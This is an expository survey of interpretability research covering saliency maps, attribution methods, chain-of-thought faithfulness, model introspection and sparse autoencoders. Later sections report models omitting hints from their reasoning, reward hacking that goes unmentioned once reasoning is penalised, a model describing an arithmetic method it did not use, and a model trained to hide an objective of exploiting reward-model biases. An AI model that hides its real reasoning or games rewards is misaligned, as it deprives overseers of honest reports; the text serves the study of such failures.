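People cannot tell by looking at a saliency map whether it depends on what the network has learned, though they tend to trust a map that highlights the right object. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this dependence in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by gradually replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output.

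Maps made from plain gradients changed when the network's layers were randomised, as they should, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while working backwards through the network, stayed the same even when every layer was random. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the answers. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines without using a trained network.

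For Integrated Gradients and gradients multiplied by the input, the results depended on how the researchers measured similarity. After they randomised the top layers, the correlation between the old and new scores fell almost to zero. But when they ignored whether scores were positive or negative, the outline of a bird remained visible, because both methods multiply by the picture. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that a small modification largely removes this outline.

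*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that some of the failures may come from the test pictures rather than the methods. If a picture shows one object on a blank background, even a badly trained network's output may depend mostly on the object, so similar maps need not be wrong. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that conclusions from images do not carry over directly to text.

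The test is still useful for ruling methods out, because a map that stays the same when the network's parameters are randomized cannot explain what the network learned. Passing is much weaker evidence that a method works, since a method that used the parameters to pick pixels arbitrarily would also pass.

### Disagreement between methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 21 had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then compared six explanation methods. They first applied them to a network that used seven facts about a defendant to predict the risk category assigned by COMPAS, and 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs put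 fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.

On images, agreement between explanation methods varied with the size of the parts they scored. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an example, agreed closely with SHAP when both scored large patches (rank correlation 0.90). SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, showed almost no agreement with Integrated Gradients when both scored individual pixels (correlation 0.001).

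Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods correctly measure different things. In the loan model above, the gradient for debt is −3 for an applicant with no debt, because taking on debt would lower the score. The gradient multiplied by the input is 0, because the applicant has no debt to lower it. Krishna and his colleagues' results for defendants fit this explanation. Gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradients multiplied by the input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs mostly disagreed.

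Sarpong and Commey therefore think that asking which method is correct is usually the wrong question, and they want researchers to report the baseline and other choices behind each score. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement between methods to differences in how they hide inputs and treat interactions, and looks for groups of examples on which the explanations agree.

This advice has not yet settled everyday practice. When Krishna and colleagues asked users how they chose between conflicting explanations, in 86% of the answers users described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who used explanation methods. Attribution was the most popular kind, used by 70.6%. Of those surveyed, 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, though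 an equal share said the methods had helped significantly. The sample is small, and people who found the methods useful may have been more willing to take part.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular attributions cannot reliably answer questions about how a model behaves near an example. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

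- Completeness: the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. When a model has only one input, completeness requires that input's score to equal the change in output from the baseline to the example. Suppose the baseline is x = 0 and the example is x = 1. One model is f(x) = x. Another model's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls to 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling. The score is 1 − 0 = 1 for both models, yet someone who wants a higher output should increase x in the first and decrease it in the second.

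The theorem assumes that the input can vary around its present value and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Reasonably large neural networks satisfy this second assumption.

Under these assumptions, take any two ways a model might behave near the example, such as rising and falling, and any rule for telling them apart using only the attribution. Then

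specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Here specificity is the probability that the rule correctly identifies a rising model, and sensitivity is the probability that it correctly identifies a falling one. Each is measured on the model for which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5 each, which add up to 1.

The result concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and his colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to predict whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. The image test was demanding because each input was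 a single pixel, and people who use saliency maps usually care about larger regions.

The theorem does not apply to gradients, and Bilodeau and his colleagues proved that gradients can reliably detect sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. In the example above, the gradient is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second. But a gradient alone does not show how far the rise or fall continues.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend this point to other methods in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might classify other examples more than the prediction alone does. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Both become informative if the model is known to be simple enough. For example, suppose the gradient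 is 1 and cannot change by more than 2 for each unit of x. Increasing x by 0.1 must then raise the output by at least 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09. The proofs cover tabular data, so how far they apply to image networks remains open.

These results don't show that attribution methods contradict themselves. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes Bilodeau's theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both. The paper's own theorem, which was checked by computer, is about the many equally accurate models that training can produce. It shows that when inputs are correlated, no complete ranking of the inputs can be both faithful to each model and stable under retraining.

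### Looking for shortcuts that nobody suspects

Developers often hope that a saliency map will reveal a shortcut they had not thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and it appeared with only one class. To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to pictures from other classes. They counted the network as relying on the shortcut if it then predicted the linked class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if no shortcut made it predict the linked class more than 10% of the time.

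When a network relied on the tag and the picture contained it, the maps usually highlighted the tag. The researchers scored each map on its similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. Four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 on the hand X-rays. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag when the network ignored it, scoring 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog pictures, plain gradients matched the ideal map slightly better when the network ignored the tag (0.76) than when it relied on the tag (0.71). None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

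Someone who doesn't suspect a tag may also look only at pictures without one, where a map cannot highlight it. In a separate experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Those who had not been told about possible shortcuts did not clearly reject the faulty classifiers, whichever of the three kinds of explanation they used. Among those who had been told, only people using a method that tests for a concept chosen in advance rejected them.

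*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanations detect unknown shortcuts and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective. Later methods rely less on a person inspecting maps one by one. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides every picture into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance across the dataset, and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of different models. This can identify a suspicious region without anyone naming the shortcut first, but a person still has to work out what in that region matters.

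### Narrow questions and interventions

Attribution has a better record when researchers use it to form a specific hypothesis and then test it. In the COVID-19 study, for example, saliency maps highlighted the side markers that DeGrave and his colleagues later swapped between patients. The effect of the swap is strong evidence that the network used the markers, regardless of how the researchers came to suspect them.

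*UNMASK* (2026) applies a similar procedure to text classifiers. It first looks for real examples in which a suspected cue suggests the wrong label. To save effort, it runs a second stage only on cues for which the classifier gives that wrong label unusually often. The second stage provides the causal evidence by changing the cue in the text and checking whether the classifier's answer changes.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) tested an attribution method on image classifiers by planting a patch in training pictures of dogs, so the researchers knew where the method's highlights should fall. As the patch became more common in those pictures, the network more often misclassified ships with the patch as dogs, and the highlights fell increasingly on the patch.

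Bilodeau and his colleagues also recommend starting with a precise question and running the model many times. Suppose the question is whether a watermark of ten pixels affects a model whose output never changes by more than its input does. If the pixels change by up to 5%, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect an effect larger than 1% more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. For a single pixel, their formula gives a 92% success rate after five runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that may act together, so this approach works only for narrow questions.

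Interventions can also test how reliable attributions are. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. The correlation between the sizes of the scores and effects was only 0.26 to 0.28, and the scores did not reliably predict whether a change would push the output up or down. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that ordinary training gives no reason to expect a close match, because it rewards accurate predictions but does not require explanations to predict the effects of interventions. The paper proposes adding that requirement to training.

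Even a tested attribution often identifies only which part of an image affected the model's answer. If covering a cow's side changes a classifier's answer, the cause could be the outline, the colour, the coat's texture or the covering itself, and separating these requires further interventions. For the networks that recognised race in X-rays, even the relevant part was hard to find, because a small part of the image was usually almost enough for them to recognise it. Removing any one region might then have little effect, although the network relied on information present in every region.

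## What language models say about their own reasoning

The simplest way to find out which patterns a language model used might be to ask it. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. Developers train "reasoning models" to produce long chains of thought, which often improves the answers.

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to a person, and faithful if it correctly reports how the model reached its output. Suppose a model labels a photograph "cow" because of the grass in it, then explains that the animal has horns and an udder. The animal may well have both, so the explanation is plausible, but it isn't faithful. Nobody could tell that it's unfaithful from the photograph and the explanation alone.

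### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, so that they know about one possible influence in advance. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public:

1. He gave each model 498 multiple-choice questions and recorded its answers.
2. He asked the questions again with a hint that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
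3. If a model switched to the hinted answer, he counted the hint as having influenced it.
4. In those cases, he had another language model judge whether the written reasoning openly relied on the hint.

Like pasting a cow onto sand, this changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young recounts, they attributed an answer to an authority, or arranged the example questions so that the right answers' positions followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted toward the attributed answer or the pattern, but their explanations mentioned neither.

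Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes research in which models used hints in the question while writing that they saw none.

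Young's own rates were higher. They ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the overall rate was 69.7%. A model's size said little about its rate, but the kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| Content of the hint | Reasoning acknowledged relying on it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
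| A hidden-looking tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the results differ because his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier study, and his judge was more lenient about what counted as an acknowledgement. When he used a second method that began with a keyword search, the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. Reasoning that mentions the professor but gives other reasons for the answer can pass a keyword search and still fail the stricter test. Some models may also have switched to the hinted answer by chance, in which case there was no influence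 to acknowledge.

People who read only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, according to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). One sign is that a model gives the same answer to a question and its reverse, with a different argument each time. It might answer "yes" when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and "yes" again when asked whether B is longer than A. A tendency to answer "yes" could explain both replies, but it appears in neither argument. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, though not entirely.

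### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that any written explanation must leave out most of what happens in a network, so one that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, finding that at least 80% of the explanations omitted the hint that had changed the answer. They then replaced each of these explanations with three dots and had the model answer again. More than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so the written reasoning had contributed to those answers.

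When three models each generated 16 explanations for the same question with the professor hint, the chance that at least one explanation mentioned the hint was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. When the hint was a metadata tag or a black square next to an option, generating more explanations barely raised this chance.

The 90% figure doesn't show that a single explanation is likely to mention the hint. If each explanation had only a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 did so would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, but someone who read only one explanation would miss the hint 87% of the time. The test with three dots shows that the reasoning affected the answer, but not that it gave the real reason for the answer. A hint pointing to option C might lead a model to write a bad argument for C, and the argument might then lead it to choose C.

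Zaman and Srivastava are right that an explanation is not necessarily false because it leaves out a hint. But if it omits the pattern that determined the model's answer, it is of little use to someone who wants to know which patterns the model uses, even if the rest is accurate.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A model's explanation can also describe a method that the model did not use. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports on the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model used parallel paths, one for the rough size of the total and another for its last digit. An estimate of about 92 and a last digit of 5, for example, give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the 1.

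When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. The method it described and the one it used both give 95, so nobody could have discovered the mismatch by checking the answer.

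The same research examined reasoning that Claude wrote before answering. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the activations matched the written steps. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. Failing to find the calculation is weaker evidence than the addition case, because the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts.

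### Penalising written reasoning

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A reward hack is a solution that earns a high score without doing the task as intended, such as a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. During the run, open discussion of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%, and the share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

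Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a run that applied a penalty to the model's reasoning. Mentions of hacking in the reasoning fell, but signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving while it was getting worse. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model.

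As the model mentions fewer of its hacks over the course of training, reasoning that doesn't mention hacking becomes weaker evidence that a solution is legitimate. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 solutions are reward hacks, and the reasoning behind the other 900 never mentions hacking. At the start of training, about 11 of the hacks go unmentioned, so a solution whose reasoning doesn't mention hacking has an 11 in 911 chance of being a hack, or 1.2%. By the end, about 36 go unmentioned and the chance is 36 in 936, or 3.8%, which is about three times as high. Reasoning that does mention a hack is still strong evidence of one.

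Accidents of this kind may not always do such damage. OpenAI discovered that some of the automatic graders it used in training recent models could read the models' reasoning, and it checked whether this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion that it had not, and adds that Anthropic has made the same mistake. Models can also fail to mention reward hacks in their reasoning when nobody has penalised that reasoning. As Young reports, Chen and colleagues found that when training made models exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

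### Do models know more about themselves than observers do?

People also misreport their reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that it had mattered, nearly all denied it.

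Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using common beliefs about what causes what, rather than by observing their own minds. In several studies, outsiders who knew only the situation gave much the same explanations as the people in it. Claude's explanation of how it added the numbers fits this pattern, since someone who had never seen its activations would also have guessed that it carried the 1.

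This suggests a stricter test, which is whether a model can explain itself better than an outsider can. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a described patient had heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Five other models then predicted what each would answer about a similar case, such as a patient who differed in one or two facts. They made each prediction with and without the explanation. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

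gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that an explanation achieves, so a rise from 75% to 82% is a gain of 7 out of 25 points, or 28%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. The models therefore seem to have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

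Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times.

An explanation can be useful even if it misdescribes how a model reached its answer. Someone who wrongly believed that Claude carries the 1 could still correctly predict its answers to other sums. The gain that Mayne and colleagues measured is therefore better evidence that explanations identify which facts matter to a model than that they describe its steps.

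Other tests of self-knowledge have given mixed results. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment on sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted the temperature of other models.

Training seems to help models explain their own computations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to do this were more accurate than other models trained to explain the same computations. Models did not always have this ability before training. Training also changes the model, so strictly speaking the model explains an earlier version of itself.

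*Self-Interpretability* (2025) asks whether models can report how much each factor affects their decisions. The researchers trained models further to have randomly chosen preferences, for example about how much each property of a flat should matter to a buyer. Because the preferences were random, a model could not have guessed them from what people usually look for in a home. The researchers confirmed from the models' choices that they had learned the preferences, then asked them how much weight they gave each factor. They concluded that models can describe how they make such decisions.

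The most direct way to test a model's reports about itself is to alter its activations and check whether the reports change. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a comparison text. He then added the difference to the activations of Claude Opus 4.1 while asking whether it detected an injected thought. In this example, the model reported an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the change. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models he tested, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time when he injected it at a suitable layer and strength.

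Lindsey counts a correct report as introspection only if it depends on the internal state it describes, was not inferred from the model's own output, and comes from an internal representation of that state rather than an impulse to say a certain word. His experiments provide only indirect evidence for the last condition. He stresses that models still usually fail and that even successful reports may contain invented details, such as a claim that the injected thought was "overly intense". Lindsey could check whether the model named the right concept because he had chosen the concept himself, but a researcher looking for a pattern that nobody has identified would have no known answer to check the report against.

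## Finding and labelling patterns inside a network

Researchers can search a model's activations for patterns instead of relying on the model's own account. Superposition spreads features over many neurons, so researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the first one's activity into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. They then name each part after the inputs that activate it.

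### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes in x, the list of activations at one place in the model, such as a middle layer as it processes one word. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its two steps as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

First, the encoder multiplies the activations by weights, adds constants, and applies a rule σ that sets most of the results to zero. The resulting list f holds one number for each part, which is zero if the part is inactive and positive if it is active. The decoder then multiplies each part's number by a learned direction in activation space and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of the original activations.

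There are usually many more parts than activations. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 parts, with 80 to 320 active at a time, for a Google model with 2,304 activations per layer.

Training minimises the loss

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The second is a penalty, in which S(f) is either the sum of the parts' activity or the number of active parts, and λ sets its weight. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the k most active parts.

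The earlier example with two neurons shows why the penalty matters. The directions for grass, snow and sea were 120 degrees apart, and a meadow half under snow had the activations (0.5, 0.87). Suppose an autoencoder has learned these three directions, S(f) is the sum of their activity, and λ is 0.1. Here are three ways it could describe the picture:

| Grass | Snow | Sea | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
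|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

The first two descriptions reconstruct the activations perfectly, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. Only the penalty favours the first, which is correct.

### How a part gets its name

A large autoencoder can have millions of parts, so researchers usually have another language model label them. They give it passages that activate a part and ask for a description. The language model then uses this description to predict the part's activity on new passages, and researchers score the description by how accurate the predictions are.

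Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that such a name depends only on the part's inputs, not on its effect on the model's output. Researchers therefore also test names by steering, which means raising or suppressing a part's activation and checking whether the output changes as the name suggests.

One of the parts of Meta's Llama 3.1 that Ronge and his colleagues tested was labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It was active on words such as "coffee" and "espresso", and on coffee-related words in German and Japanese. The model normally completed "My favorite drink is" with "a margarita", but when the researchers increased the part's activity, it wrote "coffee". When they suppressed the part and gave the model a sentence about something in a Swedish breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil, it wrote "100% natural" instead of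 "100% Arabica coffee".

These tests are good evidence that the part is related to coffee, but it may not be a unit the network itself uses, or its name may be too broad or too narrow. The parts may also leave out much of the network's activity.

### Whether the parts are the network's own units

Leask and his colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders find the correct set of parts, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further. They concluded that autoencoders of different sizes give different sets and that no size gives the correct one.

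One reason is that the penalty rewards compounds. In the snowy meadow example, the autoencoder could add a fourth direction pointing straight at (0.5, 0.87). A single part would then reconstruct the picture perfectly, and the loss would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, even though the network had stored grass and snow separately. With enough spare parts, an autoencoder can lower its loss by learning compounds such as "snowy meadow" and "snowy beach".

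Leask and his colleagues looked for compounds in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by training a small autoencoder on the 49,152 directions that a larger autoencoder had learned. The small autoencoder broke the direction for Albert Einstein into pieces that included scientists, famous people, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a direction's pieces, a language model picked the right direction out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The pieces accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions, and the breakdown doesn't show that GPT-2 uses the pieces rather than the whole. Steering would not settle this, because raising a compound also raises everything in it.

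The parts an autoencoder finds also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a part as shared if it closely matched a part of the other autoencoder in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% of the parts were shared for Pythia, a small language model, and 30% for Llama 3. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the parts in each appeared in none of the others.

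Some of the unshared parts had convincing descriptions. One, which was missing from the second autoencoder, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more reassuring results. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a part reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other runs. Their autoencoders were smaller, which Paulo and Belrose had also found to increase agreement, and their test for a match was looser. Removing the parts that reappeared almost every time damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many of the parts that almost never reappeared.

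Even the unstable parts were not simply noise, because although their directions differed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of activation space. Similarly, two surveyors can locate every point in a field using different axes, such as north and east or north-east and north-west, since the field has no axes of its own.

Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right parts. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed almost as well as the full version, but only 2% of the parts strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

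Korznikov and colleagues directly tested the link between reconstruction and feature recovery by making artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders mainly found the most common features, which contribute most to the reconstruction error. This training is therefore likely to miss a rare pattern that matters in a few important cases.

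High scores for names are not much better as evidence. On real language models, the same researchers fixed some of the autoencoder's weights at random values or kept them close to random starting points. These versions scored 0.87 for name quality, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders. On a test of changing one fact without disturbing others, they scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. When only the directions were random, the encoder could still learn when each part should be active, which makes the high naming score less surprising. But a good name still cannot show that the network uses the part's direction.

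Gerasimov and colleagues also cite experiments in which autoencoders produced plausible names for the activity of language models with random weights. Those models had learned nothing, so the patterns must have come from the text or from the untrained network's structure.

### Names that do not fit

Another part of Llama 3.1, in a later layer, was labelled "references to coffee". Ronge and colleagues found that it was also active on "coffin". They gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with "coffin", but when they suppressed the part, it used other words, such as "casket". The part therefore seems to respond to the letters "coff" rather than to coffee.

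Steering the part on sentences about drinks would not have revealed the mistake, because suppressing it would make the word "coffee" less likely whether it represented coffee or words beginning with "coff". To tell two possible names apart, a researcher must first think of both, then find an input on which they lead to different predictions.

The researchers found similar problems with two other parts. One named for Morocco responded to other words containing "mor", and one named for "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also responded to camera exposure. Other parts fitted their names well, including one for regret and sadness and one for phrases like "would have". The researchers chose these examples by hand, so the study shows that misnaming happens but not how often.

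A label can be wrong because the language model that wrote it described the part of the network incorrectly, but sometimes the part itself responds to several unrelated things. If it responds to hazards, formative experiences and photography, no short description will be both accurate and informative.

### What the parts leave out

Leask and his colleagues trained autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 parts on the same layer of GPT-2. The largest had 128 times as many parts as the smallest, but its average squared error was only 58% lower (1.14 compared with 2.72). The smaller autoencoders' error came partly from failing to capture some patterns at all. For example, an autoencoder with 1,536 parts had a part for the phrase "make sure", but the one with 768 had nothing similar. On text where this part was active, the 768-part autoencoder's error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere.

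Adding parts to an autoencoder may not remove all of its error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that large autoencoders had high error on mostly the same passages as small ones. They split the error into a portion they could predict from weighted sums of the activations and a portion they could not. In the middle layers they studied, the second portion stayed about the same size as they added parts while keeping the number active at once fixed. When they put the reconstructed activations back into the model, both portions of the error worsened its predictions roughly in proportion to their size. Some of the network's activity may therefore not consist of separate directions that an autoencoder could list.

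### Describing activations in sentences

Even a good list of a network's parts still needs interpreting. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list with a few short paragraphs of text. The method uses two modified copies of the language model under study. One takes the activations at a single token and outputs a description. The other takes only this description and outputs a reconstruction of the activations.

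The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of texts, because the describing copy otherwise wrote nonsense. They then rewarded it for descriptions from which the other copy could reconstruct the activations accurately. They measured success by the share of variance explained,

1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activations)

The share of variation in the activations that the descriptions captured is 0 for always guessing the mean and 1 for perfect reconstruction. It was 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. This share doesn't measure how much of what matters the descriptions captured. Opus 4.6 had the lowest share of the three Claude models the researchers studied, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained information the researchers expected to find.

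The descriptions can reveal patterns that nobody was looking for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. Russian appeared in the descriptions well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" in the message. The researchers therefore suspected that the model was inferring the user's native language from slight cues, and that faulty training examples had caused this. They searched the training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

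The descriptions also contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean history, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Researchers can check claims about a passage by reading it, but they cannot use the passage to check claims about what the model is considering.

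Interventions provide some evidence. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 usually completed the couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese", and other related words to match. They then had the second copy turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, but the method worked only about half the time.

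The network that writes the descriptions is itself opaque. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could infer details that the activations do not contain, much as a person might guess the rest of a story from a few words. A sparse autoencoder is much simpler and presumably has less capacity to do this.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective so that investigators could try to find it. The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal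 this.

An investigator could easily notice chocolate in odd recipes and miss the objective behind it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later ran a version of the audit with AI agents as the investigators. An agent succeeded only if it established that the model knew it was exploiting known flaws in reward models. The agents could question the model, and each group had a different combination of other tools.

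Agents with natural language autoencoders could succeed without any access to the training data. Typically, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, whether or not the agents had access to the data. They revealed features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

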